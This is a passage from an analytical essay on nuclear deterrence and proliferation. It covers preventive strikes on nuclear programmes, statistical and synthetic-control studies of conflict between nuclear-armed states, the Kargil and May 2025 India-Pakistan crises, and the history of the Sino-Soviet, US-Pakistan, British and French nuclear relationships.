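In 1979 China was barely richer per person than Vietnam, but it was far larger. Israel fits the pattern less well than it appears to in the table, because it often fought several neighbours at once. Avey has to explain those wars by the quality of Israel's forces.

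He acknowledges that his method leaves out governments that wanted to resist a nuclear state but were too frightened to try, because he looks only at countries that were already in a dispute with one and willing to act. His cases therefore cannot show how often a nuclear monopoly works by intimidation. They do show that a country without the bomb can defy a nuclear state and occasionally gain something by it, if it does not ask for too much.

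### Bombing a rival's programme

The same countries have much less freedom when they try to get the bomb themselves. In June 1981 Israel destroyed a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraq then turned to a larger, more secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered and dismantled after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Scholars still disagree about whether the Israeli attack slowed Saddam Hussein down or made him more determined.

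The attack on Syria went better for Israel. In September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a reactor in Syria's eastern desert that North Korea had helped build. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild, and a few years later it collapsed into civil war. Islamic State fighters held the area for a time, so the raid arguably kept a reactor out of their hands.

Iran is a much bigger case and is still unresolved. The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all but one of its enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The exception was a new plant at Isfahan that Iran had only just declared. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said in the Associated Press' *Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Is Still at the Isfahan Site* (2026) that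 inspectors were due to see the plant on the day the strikes began. Inspectors have never been inside, and the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, but early intelligence estimates put the delay at a few months. Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked again. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days earlier without reaching a deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

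The heavy fighting wound down in April 2026, but inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. Before June 2025 they had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors have lost track of the highly enriched uranium and about 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Grossi has said the highly enriched uranium could be enough for ten bombs. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded access again on 19 November. Iran's deputy foreign minister had already ruled out access until the war is definitely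 over.

The attackers can fairly say that Iran still has no bomb. Grossi told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). But Iran has moved some of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to an underground site too deep for American bombs to reach. Most American intelligence about the new supreme leader's interest in a weapon dates from before the war, officials say in Avaz's *Američke obavještajne službe tvrde*, so what he wants now is uncertain. The attacks have destroyed a great deal of equipment, but much less is now known about what remains, and that could become a reason for a third attack.

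### Restraint, and the years of catching up

Sole holders have been restrained in one important way. None has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945 against a country that could not retaliate with one. American restraint from 1945 to 1949 is only modest evidence of good character, because the United States had so few bombs and Western Europe was so exposed to Soviet attack. The Korean War is stronger evidence, because the United States had 299 bombs in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953 and did not use them even when Chinese troops drove its army back. But China's ally, the Soviet Union, had the bomb by then, so the United States no longer had a monopoly.

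Nuclear states have been less restrained about keeping their advantage. They often attack weaker countries with conventional weapons, but most of them would be strong enough to do that anyway, so it is hard to attribute those attacks to the bomb. Attacks on nuclear weapons programmes are different because they aim to stop the other side from getting what the attacker or its ally already has. Whether such an attack counts as abuse depends on how dangerous the other government would be with a bomb, and Israelis and Iranians may disagree about whether it is self-defence or domination.

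The years of monopoly also show only how a democratic government behaved while it was sending its soldiers home. Nobody knows what Stalin would have done if he alone had held the bomb for four years. Truman's conduct somewhat supports the case for allied possession, but it does not resolve Hall's fear about who might come after Truman.

The American monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The test did not provoke an attack, but the two arsenals remained unequal for years. The American stockpile grew from 170 bombs in 1949 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The worst crises, over Berlin and Cuba, came between 1958 and 1962, when Soviet forces could do terrible damage but were still far behind. President Kennedy's advisers considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and sounded out Moscow, but nobody attacked, and China tested a bomb the next year.

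Iraq, Syria and Iran were attacked before they had nuclear weapons. *Unfair fights*, a statistical study of rivals seeking nuclear weapons, found that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state, and that a rising state approaching equality is not especially at risk. A strong country can hurt its attacker without nuclear weapons, as the Soviet army could have done in Western Europe. War over a weak country's programme is therefore more likely, but war over a strong country's would probably kill far more people.

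## Whether nuclear-armed rivals fight less

Waltz expected nuclear-armed rivals to avoid war because neither could gain anything worth the loss of its cities. If he was right, pairs of states should fight less once both have the bomb. Political scientists have tested this with large historical datasets and still disagree about the result.

### Pairs of states, year by year

Most of the tests compare dyads, or pairs of states. Each pair counts once per year, so Greece and Turkey are one observation in 1980 and another in 1981. Researchers record whether the two states had a military dispute that year, which can mean anything from a threat to a full war. They also record other factors that affect the chance of a dispute, such as distance, trade and alliances. A regression then estimates how the chance of a dispute changes when both states have nuclear weapons and the other factors stay the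 same.

*No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) covers 566,221 pair-years from 1954 to 2010. The two states had no military dispute in 99.5 per cent of them, and both had nuclear weapons in only 1,115. Because disputes and nuclear-armed pairs are both so rare, a few unusual pairs can decide the result.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found evidence for both optimists and pessimists. War was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but such states took more risks in smaller disputes. When only one state had them, both disputes and wars were more likely.

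The study's estimate of the drop in the odds of war was far too large. According to Bell and Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), it implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. If an ordinary pair of rivals went to war once in 1,000 years, a nuclear-armed pair would do so once in 2.7 billion years. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Bell and Miller explained that they had rerun the study with its own data and code and traced the figure to a computational error.

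With better methods, Bell and Miller found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars. Nor were they significantly more prone to small clashes, once the analysis accounted for how often each pair had clashed before both states had the bomb. Bell and Miller suggested that nuclear states rarely fight each other because most are far apart and because even a conventional war between great powers is ruinous.

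Nuclear weapons could easily have a large effect on war that does not show up in these data. If similar pairs of states without the bomb fought one war per 1,000 pair-years, we would expect about one war in the 1,115 pair-years when both states had it. Seeing none would be unsurprising even if the weapons had no effect.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. They thought new nuclear states were widening their interests and quarrelling with countries they had not fought before. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed their data and found that this result depended heavily on including every pair of states in the world and treating them all alike. The robust finding was that other states are less likely to start military disputes with a nuclear-armed state. But this finding covers all possible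 attackers, most of which have no nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence of how two nuclear-armed rivals treat each other.

Rivals can also fight through others, as the Soviet Union did when it armed North Vietnam against the Americans. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) think earlier studies gave mixed results because they left out such indirect conflicts. When Atwell and Logan included these conflicts, they found that nuclear-armed pairs were significantly more likely to engage in them. Some of the violence that nuclear weapons prevent between rivals may therefore move to other countries.

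### Britain and France are not India and Pakistan

A study that pools all nuclear-armed pairs treats Britain and France as the same kind of case as India and Pakistan. Bailo and Goldsmith scored each pair for every year by how hostile the two states were and how many people died. Zero means no military dispute, and the highest score any pair reached was 7. These are their averages for ten of the 44 pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons:

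| Pair | Average conflict score | Years counted, to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 3.54 | 21 |
| United States and China | 1.09 | 47 |
| United States and Russia | 1.00 | 57 |
| United States and Pakistan | 0.93 | 21 |
| Russia and China | 0.80 | 47 |
| Britain and France | 0 | 51 |
| United States and France | 0 | 51 |
| France and China | 0 | 47 |
| Britain and Israel | 0 | 44 |
| Russia and India | 0 | 23 |

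Britain and France supply more than twice as many observations as India and Pakistan, although deterrence is not needed to explain why Britain and France have not fought each other. The five pairs with the most conflict make up about 17 per cent of the nuclear-armed pair-years but account for roughly 85 per cent of the conflict. The other 39 pairs average about 0.04, the same as pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons.

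The comparison group has a similar problem. Pairs without nuclear weapons average only 0.01, but most of them, like Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about. Comparing nuclear-armed rivals with such pairs makes nuclear weapons look dangerous, while counting friendly nuclear pairs among the rivals makes the weapons seem to prevent conflict. Nobody knows how far these two errors cancel out.

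France and China score zero, as do Russia and India, though neither pair was allied in those years. The zero for Britain and France is therefore weak evidence that nuclear weapons are safer in allied hands. Of the 44 pairs, 25 had no military dispute while both were armed. The United States and Pakistan averaged 0.93 even though they were partners for much of the period. Pairs with no serious quarrel seem to stay at peace with or without a treaty.

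### The stability-instability paradox

Rauchhaus's finding of fewer wars but more small clashes matches the stability-instability paradox, the claim that the safer two rivals feel from nuclear war, the freer they are to fight smaller wars. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, set it out in 1965.

Suppose a government could seize a border district worth 5 by losing soldiers and equipment worth 1, but would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war is below 0.4 per cent. The government may put that chance at 0.1 per cent and attack if both sides are calm and have well-protected weapons, but put it at 1 per cent and hold back if both sides are nervous and their forces are vulnerable. So the survivable forces that Waltz wanted could make small wars more common. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, doubted this, because an attacker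 could never be sure that a small war would stay under control.

Robert Powell, a game theorist, reached a similar prediction in a different way. In his model, using more conventional force improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of nuclear war. A strong defender may therefore hold back much of its army, which gives a weaker but more determined challenger a chance to succeed. India has the larger army, but Pakistan cares more about Kashmir, the territory both claim. Powell thought the nuclear risk kept India from using its full strength and so let Pakistan try to seize small areas of land.

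In Snyder's version, rivals fight small wars because they think nuclear war is unlikely. In Powell's, the weaker side starts them because its opponent takes the risk of nuclear war seriously. Cold War strategists who accepted Snyder's reasoning considered relying more on battlefield nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion. But if Powell is right, making nuclear war more likely could encourage a weak challenger.

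### Three pairs and their artificial twins

Testing the paradox properly requires knowing how much India and Pakistan would have fought without nuclear weapons. No real pair of countries is similar enough to show this, so Bailo and Goldsmith built artificial pairs for comparison.

They used a method called synthetic control. For each nuclear pair, they took 17 to 27 other pairs with a similar history of conflict, in which at most one state had the bomb. They weighted these pairs so that their combined record matched the real pair's as closely as possible before both its members had the bomb. The weighted combination then estimates how much the pair would have fought if it had never become a nuclear pair. If the real pair fought much more than estimated, the weapons may be the reason.

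They could do this for only three rivalries, because the others had too little data from before both sides had the bomb. They counted each rivalry as nuclear from when scholars think the second state had a usable weapon, which for Pakistan was eight years before its first test.

| Pair | Both armed from | Main ingredients of the twin | Conflict afterwards, compared with the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
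| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel 57%, Greece–Turkey 32% | Much higher |
| China and India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica 53%, Greece–Turkey 35% | About the same, near zero |
| North Korea and United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia 35%, Greece–Turkey 29% | Lower |

Only India and Pakistan behaved as the paradox predicts, and their rivalry is one of the two that made the idea famous. Bailo and Goldsmith point out that scholars probably studied this rivalry so much because it seemed to fit the paradox.

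They also tried limiting the theory to pairs like those in Powell's model, in which the weaker state cares more about the dispute. That explains China and India, since neither cared enough about their border to risk much for it. But North Korea is far weaker than the United States and has far more at stake, so it should have become more aggressive, but it did not. However, the comparison covers only the four years after 2006.

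Even the result for India and Pakistan is less certain than it looks. More than half of their twin is Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty in 1979, so the twin was bound to be fairly calm after 1990 regardless of nuclear weapons. Israel also had nuclear weapons, so the twin does not really show a rivalry without them. An insurgency in Indian-administered Kashmir had also begun shortly before 1990, which could have caused much of the extra fighting by itself.

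The data stop in 2010, so they leave out the worst recent violence between China and India. In 2020 more than twenty soldiers died in fights on their border, but nobody used a gun. Most of the dead were beaten, fell down steep slopes or froze. It is hard to say whether this counts for the paradox, because two nuclear powers killed each other's soldiers, or against it, because they took care to keep the fight small.

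### Kargil, 1999

The statistics cannot show why a particular fight stayed small, so the argument depends largely on what Indian and Pakistani leaders were thinking.

In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, about 1,500 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries. They occupied heights of 14,000 to 16,000 feet near the town of Kargil, where they could threaten the road that supplies Indian troops further north. Pakistan claimed the soldiers were local militants, but India proved otherwise by intercepting phone calls between the Pakistani army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and his deputy, according to Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*.

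Indian infantry fought uphill for weeks with air force support. Indian forces had crossed into Pakistani territory in the wars of 1965 and 1971, but this time the cabinet forbade it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint*, the army prepared a large counteroffensive elsewhere when the early fighting went badly, but was never ordered to launch it. In early July President Clinton refused to help Pakistan's prime minister and told him to withdraw. The fighting ended on 26 July.

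Scholars usually call a conflict a war if at least 1,000 people die in battle. Estimates of the deaths at Kargil range from about 700 to more than 1,000, so even the number of wars between nuclear powers is in dispute.

Analysts disagree about whether nuclear weapons made Pakistan bolder. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, thinks the Pakistani army believed its nuclear weapons would protect it while it seized territory. T. Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College disagrees in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*. Four generals planned the Kargil operation, and the researchers with the best access to them concluded that they had hardly thought about nuclear weapons. Musharraf had been proposing something similar for years, but his superiors had always thought it too risky. In October 1998 he became army chief himself, under a prime minister who paid little attention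 to such matters. That explains the timing without the nuclear tests, but the generals may still have felt protected by nuclear weapons even if they seldom discussed them.

It is equally unclear whether the bomb restrained India. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly argues that it must have, because the Indian public was angry, an election was coming and the government had few qualms about using force. Paul Kapur, who has debated him on the subject, quotes the Indian army chief as saying that political leaders held back to win international support. Pegahi thinks India had no need to do more. In 1965 about 30,000 Pakistanis had crossed the line and threatened the whole Kashmir Valley, while in 1999 India only had to clear some mountain posts. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle the matter.

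India also began winning before it had to decide whether to expand the war, so nobody knows what its government would have done if the assaults had kept failing.

A later crisis provides better evidence that India was deterred. After gunmen from Pakistan-based groups attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India sent its army to the border, and nearly a million soldiers from the two countries faced each other for months. India never invaded. Its national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, later said he had been fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian troops crossed the border, though he doubted it would use them. But India also had a conventional military reason for caution, because its reserves took over a month to arrive and Pakistan's were in place first.

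### Four days in May 2025

India gradually became more willing to strike. It did not attack Pakistan after gunmen killed 174 people in Mumbai in 2008. After later attacks, it raided across the Line of Control in 2016 and bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure, two of them deep in Punjab, the Pakistani heartland. India avoided military targets, but Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. The two sides then attacked each other with drones and missiles. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* describes Indian strikes on Pakistani radar and air defences. By 10 May India was hitting air bases. The two armies agreed a ceasefire that evening.

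Fewer than 200 people died in the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, according to Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025). *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls it the worst direct violence between the two countries since the 1999 Kargil war. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) calls it their most severe military confrontation since 1971. Kargil killed more people, but the 2025 attacks reached much further and used weapons that neither side had fired at the other before, including Indian cruise missiles and Pakistani ballistic missiles.

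McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from both countries. She concluded that each side thought it could control the escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, so both took greater risks with conventional weapons. Snyder's version of the paradox predicts almost exactly this. An article in South Asian Voices (2025) gives the same interpretation of the fighting. But the interviewees were speaking after the crisis had ended safely, so they may remember the two sides as having had more control than they did.

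The fighting may have ended quickly for other reasons. India wanted to punish Pakistan, not conquer it, and could do that in a few days. The United States also did much to arrange the ceasefire. Believers in deterrence can answer that American officials stepped in because they feared a nuclear war, so the bomb may have helped to end the fighting even if it did not restrain either country directly.

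Clary found that both governments tried to limit the escalation. Neither seems to have sent a piloted aircraft into the other's airspace, and they made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. But each side's actions sometimes surprised the other. One of India's last targets was the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, just over a mile from the military body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Clary said in a Reuters report that Pakistan may have found this attack more dangerous than India intended. If Pakistani commanders had thought India was trying to disable their nuclear forces, they would have had a reason to use those forces that was unrelated to the Pahalgam attack.

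Both countries declared victory. Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, examines how their conflicting accounts could affect the next crisis. If each government believes its own resolve forced the other to stop, each will probably push harder next time.

### Why a short war may be safer

McClafferty's interviewees thought they knew how to keep a war limited. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) mathematically models a war that nobody fully controls. The two states are fighting over something valuable but not vital, so neither would start a nuclear war on purpose. But accidents, misread signals or disobedient officers can still start one, and the risk grows the longer the fighting lasts.

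Let p be the defender's chance of winning the conventional war. At every moment the war may end in a nuclear exchange, at a rate n, or in a conventional victory for one side, at a rate

α / (p(1 − p))

where α measures how quickly wars end in general. This rate is lowest when p is 0.5, because evenly matched armies take longest to beat each other. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is then

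n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

which equals n multiplied by the expected length of the war. With an invented n of 1 per cent per month and α of 0.1, the results are:

| Defender's chance of winning (p) | Expected length of war | Chance of a nuclear exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 months | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 months | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 months | 0.9% |

In Schram's model, greater nuclear risk makes war less common, which supports Waltz's view that nuclear-armed rivals fight less. But a state that does fight wants to finish quickly, so it may send either fewer soldiers than it otherwise would or many more. In Powell's model, by contrast, nuclear risk always leads to restraint.

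Schram's main example of the second choice is the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, which crushed a revolution in about eight days. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later told his son that the Americans may not have had time to intervene. Schram also cites India's decision in 2019 to end the autonomy of its part of Kashmir and send in at least 40,000 more soldiers and police. Pakistan protested but did not fight. Both examples fit the model, but governments have many other reasons to want to end a revolt or political crisis quickly.

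The model also suggests that nuclear weapons can't always replace an army. If neither side cares much about the territory, a higher risk of nuclear war can make the defender unwilling to fight. The challenger knows this, so the defender needs more conventional forces to make its threat to resist believable. A state that promises to protect a distant ally could easily be in this position.

Schram assumes that the danger depends on how long a war lasts, not on what the two sides attack. If n is 1 per cent per month, two months of fighting at Kargil would have carried a risk of about 2 per cent, and four days in 2025 about 0.13 per cent. The 2025 fighting would have been as dangerous as Kargil only if its daily risk was about 15 times higher. Missiles landed a mile from a nuclear headquarters in 2025, which makes such a difference more plausible. Schram suggests that future models consider heavier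 opening attacks that raise the risk.

### How much so few cases can show

Clary counts only three serious, deadly fights between nuclear powers: the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969 and the India-Pakistan conflicts at Kargil in 1999 and in May 2025. These disprove the claim that nuclear states never fight each other directly. All three stayed limited, which fits Waltz's theory, but most fights between states without nuclear weapons stay limited too. With only three cases and several plausible explanations for each, nobody can tell how much of the restraint came from nuclear weapons.

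The absence of nuclear war puts some limit on how high the risk can have been. The five most quarrelsome pairs in Bailo and Goldsmith's table spent 193 pair-years with both sides nuclear-armed. If each pair had run a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war every year, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been about 1 in 20,000, so the risk was almost certainly lower than that. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that armed rivals will soon destroy each other. But it cannot exclude an annual risk of 1 per cent for each pair, because the chance of avoiding nuclear war would then have been about 14 per cent.

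There is even less evidence about the states that might arm next. If Iran built nuclear weapons, its arsenal would be new and vulnerable, and it would face Israel, a hostile state it had recently fought. The closest precedent is India and Pakistan, which have had repeated crises and two serious bouts of fighting since their tests in 1998, but no full-scale war. However, India and Pakistan share a border, a military hotline and decades of practice at reading each other, all of which Israel and Iran lack.

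## Whether nuclear-armed allies remain allies

A nuclear rivalry can begin between existing enemies, as it did with India and Pakistan, or when an ally gets the bomb and later changes sides. South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up, so a country that helps an ally get them should expect the ally to keep them. Dalton calls it a huge gamble to assume that even a close ally such as Poland would stay friendly for as long as it had the weapons.

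### The Soviet Union and China

In February 1950 the Soviet Union and China signed a thirty-year alliance. Nineteen years later they were fighting on their border.

In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to help China build nuclear weapons. He promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and missiles. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, argue that he was repaying Mao Zedong, who had backed him that summer after rivals in Moscow tried to remove him. The Soviets still held some things back. Their specialists could teach only the parts of a 1951 bomb design that they had worked on, and the head of China's weapons programme complained of getting outdated equipment.

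In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev then had to offer China nuclear protection in a crisis he had not expected. Soon afterwards China got hold of an unexploded American missile that Soviet engineers badly wanted to study. China handed it over months late, with a crucial part of its guidance system missing.

Khrushchev decided not to send China the model bomb. It had sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year when Moscow told Beijing, in June 1959, that sending it might wreck test-ban talks with the West. By late August 1960, every Soviet nuclear specialist had left China.

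By then, only nine of the 30 nuclear projects Moscow had promised were complete, but China still tested a bomb in October 1964. Shen and Xia think it could not have done so that year without Soviet help. A Soviet diplomat in Beijing later called withholding the model a blunder, because the decision came too late to stop the Chinese bomb and left Moscow with no leverage.

According to Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, the Soviet army roughly doubled its divisions near the Chinese border from 1965 to 1969. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited river island that both countries claimed. Mao wanted to deter a Soviet attack, but Soviet leaders saw only aggression. They apparently retaliated on 15 March, and in the following months they hinted at a nuclear strike on China's nuclear facilities.

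Chinese leaders dismissed the hints until late August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking other governments how they would react to such an attack. China then agreed to negotiate, but its leaders began to fear the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In October they fled Beijing and put their few nuclear weapons on full alert, the only time China has done so.

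Gerson finds that China's nuclear weapons had little influence on its decision to attack in March, so it would be wrong to blame the fighting on Soviet help in building them. But that help made the fighting more dangerous, because a frightened Chinese government had nuclear weapons ready to fire at the Soviet Union.

### Pakistan and the Afghan war

For most of the 1980s, the United States avoided steps that might have stopped Pakistan from building a bomb, though it never set out to help. President Jimmy Carter suspended aid in 1979 after the Americans discovered a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Then the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan, and American aid to the Afghan resistance went through Pakistan. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes how the Reagan administration worked with Congress to give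 Pakistan a five-year waiver of sanctions. Washington also agreed to a $3.2 billion aid package that was supposed to secure nuclear restraint, according to Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option*.

American officials knew that Pakistan was showing little nuclear restraint. In 1982 an envoy told Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's nuclear activities, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. In a 1984 letter, Reagan asked Zia to keep uranium enrichment to 5 per cent, which is enough for reactor fuel but not for a bomb. Reagan's arms control director wanted the letter to threaten an end to aid, but it contained no explicit threat, as Burr (2015) shows in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*. Zia's reply did not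 mention the limit.

In August 1987 an American official told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium beyond 90 per cent. Zia laughed it off. A few weeks earlier American agents had arrested a Pakistani who was trying to buy special steel for the centrifuges. A recent law called for cutting off aid in such cases, but Reagan refused to apply it, citing national security.

From 1985, American aid to Pakistan also depended on the president certifying every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, kept certifying this until October 1990, when Bush concluded that Pakistan had a bomb. Washington then banned aid. The Soviet army had left Afghanistan the year before, so the Americans enforced their rules only when they no longer needed Pakistan and it already had a bomb.

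Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work, ran a network that supplied nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya for almost two decades, according to IPI, a New York research institute. North Korea paid in missile technology, Libya bought centrifuge and warhead designs, and Iran built secret enrichment plants, the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* reports. Pakistan arrested Khan on 31 January 2004, according to MacCalman (2016). People still dispute how much of the network's trade the Pakistani government approved.

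If Khan's sales went on for almost two decades, they began in the mid-1980s, when Pakistan was one of Washington's most important partners. Pakistan didn't have to change sides for its programme to harm American interests. The United States has since gone to war with one of Khan's customers, partly over its enrichment of uranium. Dalton writes that some American officials also worry that Pakistan is developing long-range missiles to deter the United States.

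### Suez, 1956

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, taking it from a largely British and French company. Britain, France and Israel secretly planned an invasion and began it at the end of October. President Dwight Eisenhower was furious, and the Soviet Union made a nuclear threat. Britain was running short of dollars, and the United States would not help it support the pound until it agreed to leave Egypt. Britain accepted a ceasefire within days of landing troops, and the last British and French soldiers left in December.

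Britain was the only nuclear power among the three invaders at Suez. France did not test a bomb until 1960, so Suez is not evidence of how to restrain a nuclear-armed France. Britain's bomb did not help it resist the United States, an ally that controlled its credit, because no British government would have threatened Washington to save the pound.

However, the pressure came after the invasion had started and Moscow had made its threat. For about a week, the United States faced the risks of a war it opposed and had not yet stopped. Khrushchev was in a similar position over Jinmen two years later, but he had no equally quick way to make China back down. He could punish Mao by withholding help with a future bomb, but that did not restrain him.

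### Britain and France after Suez

British leaders concluded from the Suez crisis that they should never again diverge so far from American policy, while French leaders became more convinced that they needed their own bomb.

British scientists helped the United States build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with every other country, including Britain. Britain built its own bomb, and in 1958 the two countries signed an agreement under which they share weapon designs and materials. Britain has relied on American submarine-launched missiles since the 1960s. The two governments have disagreed since then, notably when Britain refused to send troops to Vietnam, but the alliance has never been in serious danger.

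France was a much more difficult ally. In 1966, when France already had nuclear bombers in service, Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's military command and told American troops to leave the country. He kept France in the treaty, though an American official could easily have concluded that France was lost as an ally. In the 1970s the United States secretly gave the French weapons programme technical help, which Chevreuil cites as a precedent for assisting allies so that their weapons are safe and fit American strategy. France returned to the military command in 2009.

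### Ways of keeping a hold on an ally's weapons

The Americans have used very different arrangements with their European allies:

| Arrangement | Example | Who can decide to fire | What Washington can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing under American custody | US bombs in Germany or Italy | Only the American president can release the bombs | The bombs themselves, at once |
| Technical dependence | Britain | The British prime minister | Missiles and technical support, with an effect over years |
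| Full independence | France | The French president | Only general help, such as trade and intelligence |

Under NATO's sharing arrangements, allied pilots train to drop American bombs, but American forces guard the bombs until the president releases them. An ally that turned hostile would have the aircraft but not the bombs. Türkiye came fairly close to testing this in July 2016, when its authorities arrested the commander of Incirlik air base after a failed coup. The United States is thought to keep some of its bombs at the base. The episode alarmed many Americans, but the United States kept custody of the bombs.

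Technical dependence constrains an ally less than it appears to. A British submarine on patrol carries its missiles with it and does not need American permission to fire them. If Washington cut off support during a crisis, the British force would decay over the following years, too slowly to affect an immediate decision in London. Dependence therefore influences an ally's general policy much more than its actions in an emergency.

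An ally's own nuclear weapons add to deterrence only because its protector cannot stop it from using them. Suppose again that an ally under attack would want to retaliate in 60 per cent of cases, while the American president would agree in only 5 per cent. Giving the ally its own weapons then raises the chance of retaliation by 55 percentage points, all from cases in which the Americans would have refused.

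Wider nuclear sharing appeals to some of Chevreuil's interviewees because it seems to satisfy the allies while keeping them aligned with American strategy. The arithmetic suggests it can't fully do both. Custody can still be worthwhile if the enemy overestimates the president's willingness to fire, or if the bombs reassure an ally that would otherwise build its own.

One ally's attempts to control another can also damage the alliance. In 1958 China asked the Soviet Union for help in building nuclear submarines, and the Soviet Union proposed a jointly owned fleet instead. Mao took this as an attempt to control China, and he later dated the break between the two countries to that year. De Gaulle disliked American control almost as much, but the United States did not make French obedience a condition of the alliance.

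### Why some alliances lasted

The record can be set out roughly as follows:

| Protector and ally | Ally's government | Dependence on protector | Shared enemy | Ally on the front line? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China | Communist dictatorship | High until 1960 | United States | Yes | Border fighting in 1969 |
| United States and Pakistan | Military rule for most of the 1980s | High for aid and arms | Soviet Union, until it left Afghanistan | Yes | Aid ended in 1990; technology spread |
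| United States and Britain | Democracy | High | Soviet Union, later Russia | No | Still allied |
| United States and France | Democracy | Low | Soviet Union, later Russia | No | Still allied |

Dependence on the protector does not explain much about which allies stayed. China depended heavily on Soviet help and broke away, while France depended very little on the United States and remained an ally. Britain and France are both democracies, far from the front line, and have no border with the United States to dispute. With only two lasting cases in the table, nobody can tell which of these factors kept them loyal. Israel is some evidence that an ally on the front line can remain a close partner, but it has also drawn the United States into its conflicts, so the lasting friendship did not remove the danger to the protector.

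An ally's reason for wanting the bomb may be a better guide to whether the alliance will last. Pakistan wanted it mainly because of India, which the United States had no wish to fight. Mao wanted a great power's independence, and he was more willing than Khrushchev to risk a confrontation with the Americans over Taiwan. Britain and France built their weapons chiefly against the Soviet Union, which was also the United States' main enemy. But France also wanted independence, so that motive alone does not predict a split.

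By these standards Japan and Poland resemble Britain politically, but their geography is more like Pakistan's. Dalton thinks the risk to the United States from British and French weapons has stayed fairly low because neither country is on the front line. He would not expect the risk from Japanese or Polish weapons to stay as low.

### Whether anyone could have known

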